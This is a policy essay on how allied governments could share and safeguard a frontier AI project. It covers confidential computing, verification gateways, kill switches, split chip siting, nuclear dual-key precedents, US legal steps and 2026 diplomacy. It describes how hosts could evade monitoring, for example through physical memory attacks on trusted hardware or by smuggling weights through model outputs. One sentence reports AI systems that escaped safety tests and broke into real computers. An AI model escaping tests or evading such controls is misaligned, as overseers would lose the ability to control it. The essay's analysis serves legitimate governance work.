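The slowdown is also acceptable. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same server with confidential computing on and off. A well-configured system lost about 1–3% of its speed when running models and 10–13% when training them, so a 100-day training run would take roughly 110 to 115 days. The study covered only one server with eight chips, whereas a frontier training run also has to encrypt traffic between thousands of servers. It also did not test whether the protection works.

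Trusted execution environments may not protect secrets from someone with physical access to the server. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue attached inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted protected secrets, including keys that sign attestation reports. Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) both replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind, and AMD does not plan a fix.

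Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers waiting for better hardware unrealistic and proposes certificates that prove which organisation manages a machine. These would reassure a customer who trusts that organisation to guard its building. However, the scheme assumes that attackers cannot access the organisation's machines, but a host state's police can access them.

Partners would also have to trust the manufacturers, which vouch for the keys that sign the reports. Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, and the US government might be able to order one of them to vouch for a false report. Confidential computing therefore protects well against hackers and dishonest employees but poorly against the leading state. Sealed cases that erase their keys when opened could make a seizure slower and less useful. Banks use small devices of this kind, but nobody has protected a frontier data centre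 this way.

### Checking what a data centre is running

Partners would also want to know whether the host was secretly using the shared chips to train its own model. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* points out that an inspector walking through a data centre would see no physical difference between permitted and forbidden calculations. It describes controls built into chips as possible in principle but several years away.

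One approach is for the chips to certify their own work. Under a design in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the operator would declare whether each job was training a model or running one, and where in memory the weights and data were. Software on the machine would check the declaration and could test whether the model had the required properties. The design fails if someone has tampered with the chips, because the chips could then exchange data without recording it. *PAL*M* (2026), a research system for proving facts about a model and how it was trained or used, similarly assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware.

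Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the declared jobs and compare the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the weights, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls "a tall order".

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, try to avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust. They would put a gateway on every cable into and out of a data centre. The gateway would send the inspectors a short fingerprint of each batch of data, and the operator would store the data itself. Inspectors could later pick fingerprints at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would catch at least one false record with a probability of:

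1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

Both sides could watch the gateway through optical splitters, which copy the light in a cable without letting the watcher interfere with it.

So far this design has only been simulated in software. The simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical cable at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second, about 2,500 times as much. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months. The harder problem is that an operator could hide information in a model's ordinary answers. In their worst case, the operator of a very large data centre could smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days, although making the model's answers exactly repeatable would prevent much of this leakage. Guards would also have to make sure that the building had no secret cable or transmitter.

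None of these methods covers chips that the partners don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews the technical measures in eight proposals for AI treaties and concludes that finding hidden chips would be the first task to become impossible if dangerous models came to need less compute. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A host that had copied the weights could run many copies of the model at one of these smaller sites.

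### Half the chips in the United States

Putting half of the project's chips in other founding countries would prevent the United States from seizing all the chips at once. If the eight allies hosted equal parts of that half, each would have about 6% of the total, too little to be worth seizing for its computing power.

How well split siting protects the partners depends on how many chips the United States has outside the project. Suppose the project used a fifth of the world's AI compute, with half of that in allied countries. The allied half would be 10% of the world total, while about 72% is in the United States if Epoch AI's estimate still holds. If Washington seized its half of the project and added the chips of American companies, it could have about seven times as much compute as the allied half. Split siting therefore works only alongside a limit on training outside the project, and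 a government willing to seize data centres would probably ignore that limit too.

Splitting the chips also doesn't protect the weights if every site has a full copy. A small ally that seized its 6% of the chips would get the whole model, just as the United States would. The founders could instead keep half of the model's layers in America and half in Europe, so that neither side could run it alone. But models produce text in small pieces, one after another, and each piece would require a round trip across the Atlantic. At about 0.07 seconds per round trip between New York and London, an answer of 1,000 pieces would take at least 70 seconds longer. The delay might be tolerable for research, because the project could keep its chips busy by handling many requests at once, but it would be much worse for customers. Anyone who copied both halves would also still have the whole model.

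Even so, the allied half would let the partners continue with the latest model if the United States withdrew, provided they could unlock a copy. A rule requiring American consent to every unlocking would remove this option, so the partners might want an exception for a seizure.

### Who can press the kill switch

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a kill switch, which would stop the chips from working. Forethought's plan leaves open whether one founder could use the switches alone.

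If any founder could, New Zealand could stop the whole project, and could threaten to do so whenever it wanted a concession. Mistakes would be more likely too. If each founder had a 2% chance each year of triggering the switch through error, hacking or bad faith, and these risks were independent, the chance of at least one shutdown would be:

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%

If four founders had to act together, as they must to block a major decision, the chance would be about 0.002%. But four governments might take days to agree, and a host could copy the weights in that time. The founders could compromise by letting any one of them pause the machines for two or three days, perhaps once a year, and requiring four to agree to any longer pause.

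The host could disable a simple switch in obvious ways, such as cutting the cable if the switch depended on a signal from abroad. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest shutting off a site's electricity as a last resort, which would work against a disobedient company but not against the government that controls the power supply.

A licence that expires would be harder to defeat. Each chip would need a new digital permit at regular intervals, signed by enough founders, and would stop if none arrived. Cutting the cable would therefore shut the data centre down. To get around this, the host would have to alter the chips or move the weights to chips without the lock. The host could still use the machines until the last permit expired, so permits would need to be short. But if they lasted only a day, a network failure could halt the whole project by accident.

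Chips with such a lock are not on the market, and Nvidia, the largest maker, does not want to build them. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025) argues that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Chinese regulators had just summoned the company over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Nvidia has a commercial reason to object, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington could switch off. But a hidden weakness in the lock could also let a hacker shut down hospitals or power grids that use the same chips.

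Checks on chips' location have more political support. The Chip Security Act, a bill meant to stop smuggling to China, would require a way to verify where advanced chips are. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that the bill also orders a study of further controls, which could include a kill switch.

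The chip industry's trade association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who co-sponsored the bill says Nvidia privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, also finds location checks feasible, though with significant shortcomings. The annual defence bill now includes language from the Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). A senior House Republican released that text on 8 December, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

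Partners could use similar checks to confirm that nobody had moved the project's chips. But the American system would report to American regulators, so partners would need their own access to the results.

### Dual keys on American nuclear weapons

The United States has shared physical control of weapons with its allies before. Between 1958 and 1963, Britain hosted 60 American Thor nuclear missiles. A British officer's key started the launch and an American officer's key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear launch.

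Britain's key worked only on those missiles, so it could not stop the United States from firing others or sending bombers from elsewhere. For American bombers based in Britain, the government had only an understanding that the two countries would jointly decide whether to use them in an emergency. Britain could have had a dual key for the American cruise missiles that arrived in 1983 if it had bought them, but it chose not to. An AI partner's veto would similarly cover only the joint data centres, leaving the host free to use its other models.

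The Americans also worried that allies might use the weapons without permission. In 1960 members of Congress visiting Europe found allied aircraft loaded with American bombs and guarded by a single American sentry. Two years later President Kennedy ordered coded locks, now known as permissive action links, for nuclear weapons in Europe. The United States made the locks and held the codes. In an AI project the allies would instead want machines in the United States to have a lock that American engineers could not open, which has no precedent in nuclear sharing.

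Unlike the lock on a bomb, which only has to hold until guards can recover the weapon, a lock on model weights has to hold indefinitely, because a host that breaks it once can keep a copy of them.

Host countries can also apply pressure by cutting off electricity. After a failed coup in July 2016, Turkish authorities cut mains power for about a week to Incirlik air base, where the United States is widely believed to store nuclear bombs. The base ran on generators. A large AI data centre would need its own power station to keep running through a similar cut, and the host could still stop fuel deliveries.

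### What partners could have today

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What a determined host could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A key split among several holders | In use, though not for a joint AI project | Keep a readable copy from training |
| Confidential computing | On sale | Attack hardware in its possession |
| Data centres in several countries | In use by companies | Seize its own part and add other chips |
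| Location checks on chips | Feasible, with a US bill pending | Copy the weights and leave the chips in place |
| A gateway that fingerprints all traffic | Design and software simulation | Use a channel that the gateway misses |
| Certificates of what chips are running | Research designs | Tamper with the chips |
| Kill switches or licences held by several governments | Proposed | Remove the lock or use other chips |

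If partners had to sign an agreement now, they could get the first three measures. These would make it harder for individuals to steal the weights and would leave the allies with working machines after a break-up. The measures would not stop the United States from taking the model and continuing alone. To deter that, the partners would still need their leverage over chip-making.

### Spies and security clearances

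The same measures affect the risk of theft by outsiders. Suppose spies have a 10% chance of stealing any one founder's share of the key. If the thefts are independent, the chance that they get at least six of the nine is only about 0.006%. But they could ignore the shares and attack a site where the model is running. With ten such sites, each with a 2% chance of a successful theft per year, the chance of at least one theft is:

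1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%

Spreading the model among several countries helps guard against the host, but it also gives thieves more places to try. If the chance of theft were 2% with one site, a made-up figure, it would be higher with several similar sites. Two or three heavily guarded sites might be a reasonable compromise.

Every country's vetting would also have to be good enough for the others, as the Khan theft at Urenco showed. Forethought chose the Five Eyes countries as founders partly because they already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The other four founders would have to join those arrangements or negotiate new ones. Japan, for example, only introduced security clearances for sensitive economic information in 2025.

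The investigations would be cheap compared with the chips. If 1,000 people earning $400,000 a year each waited six months for clearance, the project would spend $200 million on staff who could not yet see its secrets. It could easily afford that, but the delay would matter more, because the American lead is only months long. Some of the best candidates would also fail the investigation or refuse to undergo it, including many Chinese-born researchers in American laboratories.

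The project could reduce the delay by letting most engineers use the model without being able to copy it. If only 100 of the 1,000 needed direct access to the weights, it could vet those people first and most thoroughly, and give every founder the right to object to any of them.

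## The legal and political steps from a national project to an international one

American companies own the frontier models that allies would want to share, so the US government would need rights over a model before it could promise anyone else a vote on it. It would then need laws, agreements and money, and somebody could block the process at every step.

| Step | Main legal instrument | Who can block it |
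|---|---|---|
| Gain authority over a developer | A contract, a licensing law, shares, or an act taking the company over | The company, Congress or the courts |
| Permit sharing with foreign governments | An act of Congress | Either house, 41 senators, or a president's veto |
| Settle exports, secrecy and inventions | Commerce Department rules, security agreements, licences | The agencies, Congress, owners of the technology |
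| Sign an interim agreement | A treaty or an executive agreement | 34 senators for a treaty; any essential partner |
| Transfer assets and staff | Licences, leases, an agreement with the host state | Lenders, landlords, and engineers who resign |
| Fund the project | Appropriations acts | Either house, or the president |
| Provide for exit and renegotiation | Clauses in the agreement and in the act | Any member that gains from delay |

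Some of these steps could happen at the same time. But partners should want the act of Congress before they contribute anything, as Britain learned in 1946.

### Four ways to gain control of a company

A contract is the quickest route, because federal agencies already have the power to sign one. By July 2025 the Defense Department had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. These are mainly for services, and a government that wanted to share the weights would have to negotiate for them specifically. Under the Pentagon's procurement rules, the government's rights over software depend largely on who paid to develop it. If the company paid for everything, the government usually gets little more than a customer's licence. If both paid, it normally gets "government purpose rights", which let it pass the software to foreign governments and international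 organisations but not use it commercially. An international project that planned to sell access to its models would need broader rights.

The company can also refuse the terms. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president require companies to put government orders ahead of other business. He instead labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued. No court has decided whether the act could be used to force a developer to hand over its model weights.

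Regulation would leave the company privately owned. Congress could require a licence for every large training run, which would give the government a veto over those runs without the cost of owning the company. Existing export controls provide part of this power, as the withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June showed, but they cover who may receive a model, not whether a company may train it.

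The US government could also acquire shares in AI companies. In August 2025 it took about 10% of Intel in return for grants it had already promised the chipmaker. Two months earlier, as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy US Steel, it had obtained a "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. A similar share in an AI company could give the government a veto over training runs and releases, and would cost it almost nothing. But US Steel's buyer accepted the golden share because the sale needed government approval, and an AI company would need a comparable reason to agree.

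Nationalisation would give the government the most control, but it is the hardest route legally. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he could not do this without authority from Congress. To nationalise an AI developer, Congress would have to pass an act and compensate the owners. Compensating the owners of a company worth $1 trillion in full would cost roughly as much as a year of American defence spending. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Court held that trade secrets can be property, so a developer could probably demand payment even if the government took only a copy of its weights.

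Early in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a question in an online session about whether the government might nationalise his company. He replied that he had long thought building AGI might be better as a government project, though he considered this unlikely on the current course. Supporters of government control can argue that officials answer to voters and that a single public owner could stop companies from racing one another. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute opposes government control of AI in any form.

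Both supporters and opponents of nationalisation can cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Supporters can ask why a private company should decide what an elected government's armed forces may do. Opponents can reply that if the government had owned the models, nobody could have refused. This reply is quite strong against a purely national project but weaker against one in which several allies would have to approve military uses, which is one reason to consider nationalisation and conversion together.

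### A statute that permits sharing

No American law forbids sharing AI the way the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forbade sharing atomic data. A president could therefore begin converting a national project into an international one without Congress, much as Roosevelt did with Churchill. An act of Congress would still be worth the delay, because it could name the partners, state what they may receive, approve the voting rules and override older laws that conflict with them. The 1962 act that created COMSAT gave American negotiators a similar statutory basis for the Intelsat talks.

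Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so 41 can stop one. The Republican Party's losses in the November midterm elections (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*) will leave President Trump more dependent on Democratic votes. An AI act would need votes from senators who distrust AI companies, senators who distrust foreign governments, and some who distrust the president. That seems possible for a narrow law on testing or incident reports, but much harder for one that gives allies votes on American AI.

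### Exports, secrets and inventions

The Commerce Department controls exports of most technology with military uses, and it can change its rules without a new law. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. A partner that relied only on an export licence would therefore have very little assurance of continued access.

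The rules also apply inside the United States. If an American engineer shows controlled technology to a Dutch colleague in California, the law can treat this as an export to the Netherlands. A joint laboratory would need a general exemption for its staff, or it would have to apply for licences person by person.

Under the executive order on classified information, American officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or had produced for it. This usually excludes a private company's model weights, however dangerous they may be. If the government took control of the weights, it could classify them, and it would then need a security agreement with every country that received them. Converting a national project into an international one could therefore begin by making the technology more secret, so the partners would have to settle access rules before the government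 classified anything.

The agreement would also have to settle who owns improvements to the model and who pays for old lawsuits. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Foreign governments would presumably refuse to inherit claims of that size, so the company or the United States would have to keep them.

### Whether the agreement would bind the next president

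| Form of agreement | American approval | How a later government could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | Congress can override it with a later law, and presidents have withdrawn without asking the Senate |
| Executive agreement backed by Congress | An act passed by both houses | Congress can repeal the act; the president may be able to withdraw unless the act forbids it |
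| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president's signature | The next president can end it, and it generally gives way to existing laws |

All three forms can bind the United States under international law, even after the government changes. But American courts apply a later act of Congress even if it contradicts a treaty. Other countries could complain or retaliate, but they could not make an American court enforce the original agreement.

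A treaty is harder to approve than an act of Congress but not clearly harder to end. President Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan without the Senate's consent, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to rule on the dispute. In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the UN climate convention, which the Senate had approved in 1992. Congress has tried to prevent a president from withdrawing alone in one case, with a 2023 law that forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested that law.

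Partners would probably do best with an executive agreement that Congress had approved and that the president could not end alone. Both houses would have voted for it, including the House, which must approve the funding. The United States joined Intelsat in 1964 through an executive agreement, without submitting it to the Senate as a treaty. A new Congress could still repeal the arrangement, since no Congress can bind the next one, but it would have to do so openly.

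### Machines, staff, money and exit

Much of what a national AI project uses would not belong to it. Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing power, so a new body would need the cloud companies' consent to take over the contracts, or would have to sign new ones. Lenders and other investors may have rights over the remaining assets. If the government itself had acquired the model weights, Congress would have to authorise it to give them away.

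The agreement would also have to give the project's property legal protection. Under a 1945 law, the president can make an international organisation's property in the United States immune from search and confiscation, but can withdraw that immunity by executive order. The president is also the person most likely to order a seizure, so partners should ask Congress to write the immunity into the act.

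Staff are harder to transfer than property. Engineers can resign, and California does not enforce most contracts that bar them from joining a competitor. A project that paid civil-service salaries might acquire a company but lose the people who knew how to train its next model. It could instead hire the company as a contractor and leave the engineers on the company's payroll, as MacAskill and Belfield both propose.

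Congress often authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another, and officials may not promise money that Congress has not yet provided. The American share of MacAskill's plan is $578 billion, or about $116 billion a year over five years, which is more than four times NASA's annual budget. Even if Congress approved the money, the administration might not spend it. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let the Trump administration withhold about $4 billion in approved foreign aid.

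The final clauses would cover exit and renegotiation. When the Senate approved the IAEA's Statute in 1957, it attached a condition that the United States would leave the agency if members adopted an amendment the Senate had rejected. The Senate might well want the same protection for AI, which would make it harder to renegotiate a reduction in American votes. Partners therefore have another reason to want votes that change automatically, since the United States could then prevent the change only by breaking the agreement.

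### China's steps and its own organisation

Converting a Chinese project would require fewer formal approvals. The Communist Party's leaders would make the decision, the State Council (China's cabinet) would oversee the negotiations, and the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress would ratify the agreement. The government already has ways to direct the companies. A state-linked fund has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary since 2021 and can appoint a director. Companies also need permission to export certain technologies, which since 2020 have included algorithms like the ones TikTok uses to recommend videos.

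No opposition party or independent court could stop China from turning a national AI project into an international one. Ministries and rival companies could still delay it, and Alibaba and Tencent have foreign shareholders who would want compensation. China's leaders could also reverse the agreement as quickly as they approved it, and a foreign partner could not turn to a Chinese parliament or court for help.

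China's main international proposal, the World AI Cooperation Organization, would not require any of these steps. It is meant to coordinate rules and help more countries use AI. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, with a headquarters planned for Shanghai, and China launched it a year later. On 17 July 2026 President Xi Jinping called in Shanghai for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China has shown no sign of intending to put its companies' models or chips under the organisation's control. The organisation could still make an American-led project harder to assemble, because Washington objects to countries joining both it and Pax Silica.

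### Where governments stood in late 2026

Governments discussed AI for much of 2026, but their main proposals are for oversight or talks rather than joint development. The exception is the European laboratory, whose founders have no frontier model to share.

The United States has the most restrictive position. In *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, Stan (2026) reports that before a September meeting in North Carolina, a White House official said the United States would ask other G20 members not to create new institutions to govern AI. Canada planned to argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The G20 cannot compel anyone, but governments use its agreed language to justify their domestic policies. Its leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

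*Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a statement made on 22 September by leaders and ministers of 21 countries, together with the European Commission. They want companies to test AI models before release and to give qualified outside experts enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to consider a new body to set standards, check compliance and bring states together when AI passes agreed thresholds. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

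The signatories have some bargaining power. Canada, Australia, Germany and the Netherlands all signed, and under MacAskill's plan those four could together block a major decision. Without such a plan, only the Netherlands, through ASML, has an obvious way to put serious pressure on the leading developers. France did not sign, though it helped to found the European laboratory ten weeks later. Its reasons are not public, but a government may be happy to pay for joint research while avoiding joint supervision of its own companies.

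Britain has a separate proposal, the Manchester Compact. Stanciuc reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Staying out of the September statement may make it easier for him to approach the United States, but he would still be asking it for an international agreement just after it spent its own G20 presidency resisting new institutions.

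### Whether the US–China dialogue met

The United States and China have held at least one official session on AI this year. It took place during September's trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American announcement used "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, in the dialogue's name, while the Chinese one used "AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

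The next session was due in November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said their meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The leaders met on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that a human should be involved in any major military action. The Chinese foreign ministry's account described no specific safety mechanism. Five days after the meeting, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), in Caixin, still described the next dialogue as set for November. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session since, so the dialogue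 itself may not have met again.

The incident channel is also unfinished. It is unclear which incidents would justify using it (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments have not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 expected negotiators to work on these gaps by defining what counts as a major risk and setting deadlines for reports. It also quoted California state senator Jerry McNerney, who suggested that California could begin cooperating before the federal government. California could exchange ideas with China, but the US Constitution forbids states from making treaties.

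Abiri points out that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong, and thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. That would be useful, but each country would still fully control its own AI. The White House wants to keep that control. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A new American rule further restricting China's access to AI chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

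### What might change Washington's mind

A crisis is the most likely cause of a sudden change, but it would not necessarily lead to joint development. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments agreed on a convention requiring early warning of nuclear accidents. Each agreement dealt with the danger that had just frightened people, and none transferred control of a national programme. The September statement was already a response to AI systems that had escaped safety tests and broken into real computers, and it called for testing and a supervisory body.

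Catastrophes have occasionally led governments to share control. Five years after the Second World War, France proposed putting French and West German coal and steel under a common authority, and four other countries joined them. But West Germany was still occupied and hoped the plan would help it recover some independence. A country leading in AI would start from a much stronger position. A crisis could also make it more secretive, as the discovery of Soviet spies made the United States in 1946. The effect might depend on the kind of crisis. An accident in an American laboratory would strengthen the case for foreign oversight, while a theft by China would probably favor a closed national project.

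Allied pressure would work more slowly. It would be most effective if the countries that supply chip-making equipment agreed on one limited request, such as a vote on major releases, and made it before America had built substitutes. In 2026 they did not all sign the same statement. Japan, which supplies important chip-making materials and machines, did not join the September call.

High costs could make foreign partners more attractive to Washington, but only if private money ran short. As long as investors are willing to pay for each new generation of models, foreign governments have little to offer except chips and political support. If a single training run cost $1 trillion, companies might ask Washington for help, and Congress might prefer to share the cost with other countries. The history of the space station suggests that Congress should check any promised savings carefully.

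Forethought has proposed that governments agree, before a crisis arrives, on thresholds of AI capability that would trigger an international convention. When AI crossed them, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems that an intelligence explosion would create. Forethought thinks this could be feasible if governments agreed quickly enough, but is unsure whether the enforcement and technical details would work.

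The plan has a reasonable chance of appealing to other governments, because the 21 countries also want states to meet when AI crosses agreed thresholds. It would require less of Washington than giving up control. If the American lead is still about seven months, a one-month pause would use up about 14% of it, assuming Chinese developers continued at full speed and nobody stole the American work during the pause.

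But a month is very little time for negotiation. Delegates at San Francisco in 1945 took two months to agree on the UN Charter, even though the great powers had prepared a draft the previous autumn. The Charter came into force almost six months after the conference opened. A pause that long would use up most of a seven-month lead, and Washington would be under great pressure to resume. The convention would therefore need draft treaties ready before anyone crossed a threshold.

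It would also need an American law. No existing statute clearly lets the president order every private developer to stop training for a month, and a company could ask a court to block such an order. Congress could grant the power in advance, with a fixed time limit and an independent body to judge whether AI had crossed the threshold. Otherwise the president would depend on companies to stop voluntarily when each had the most to gain by continuing.
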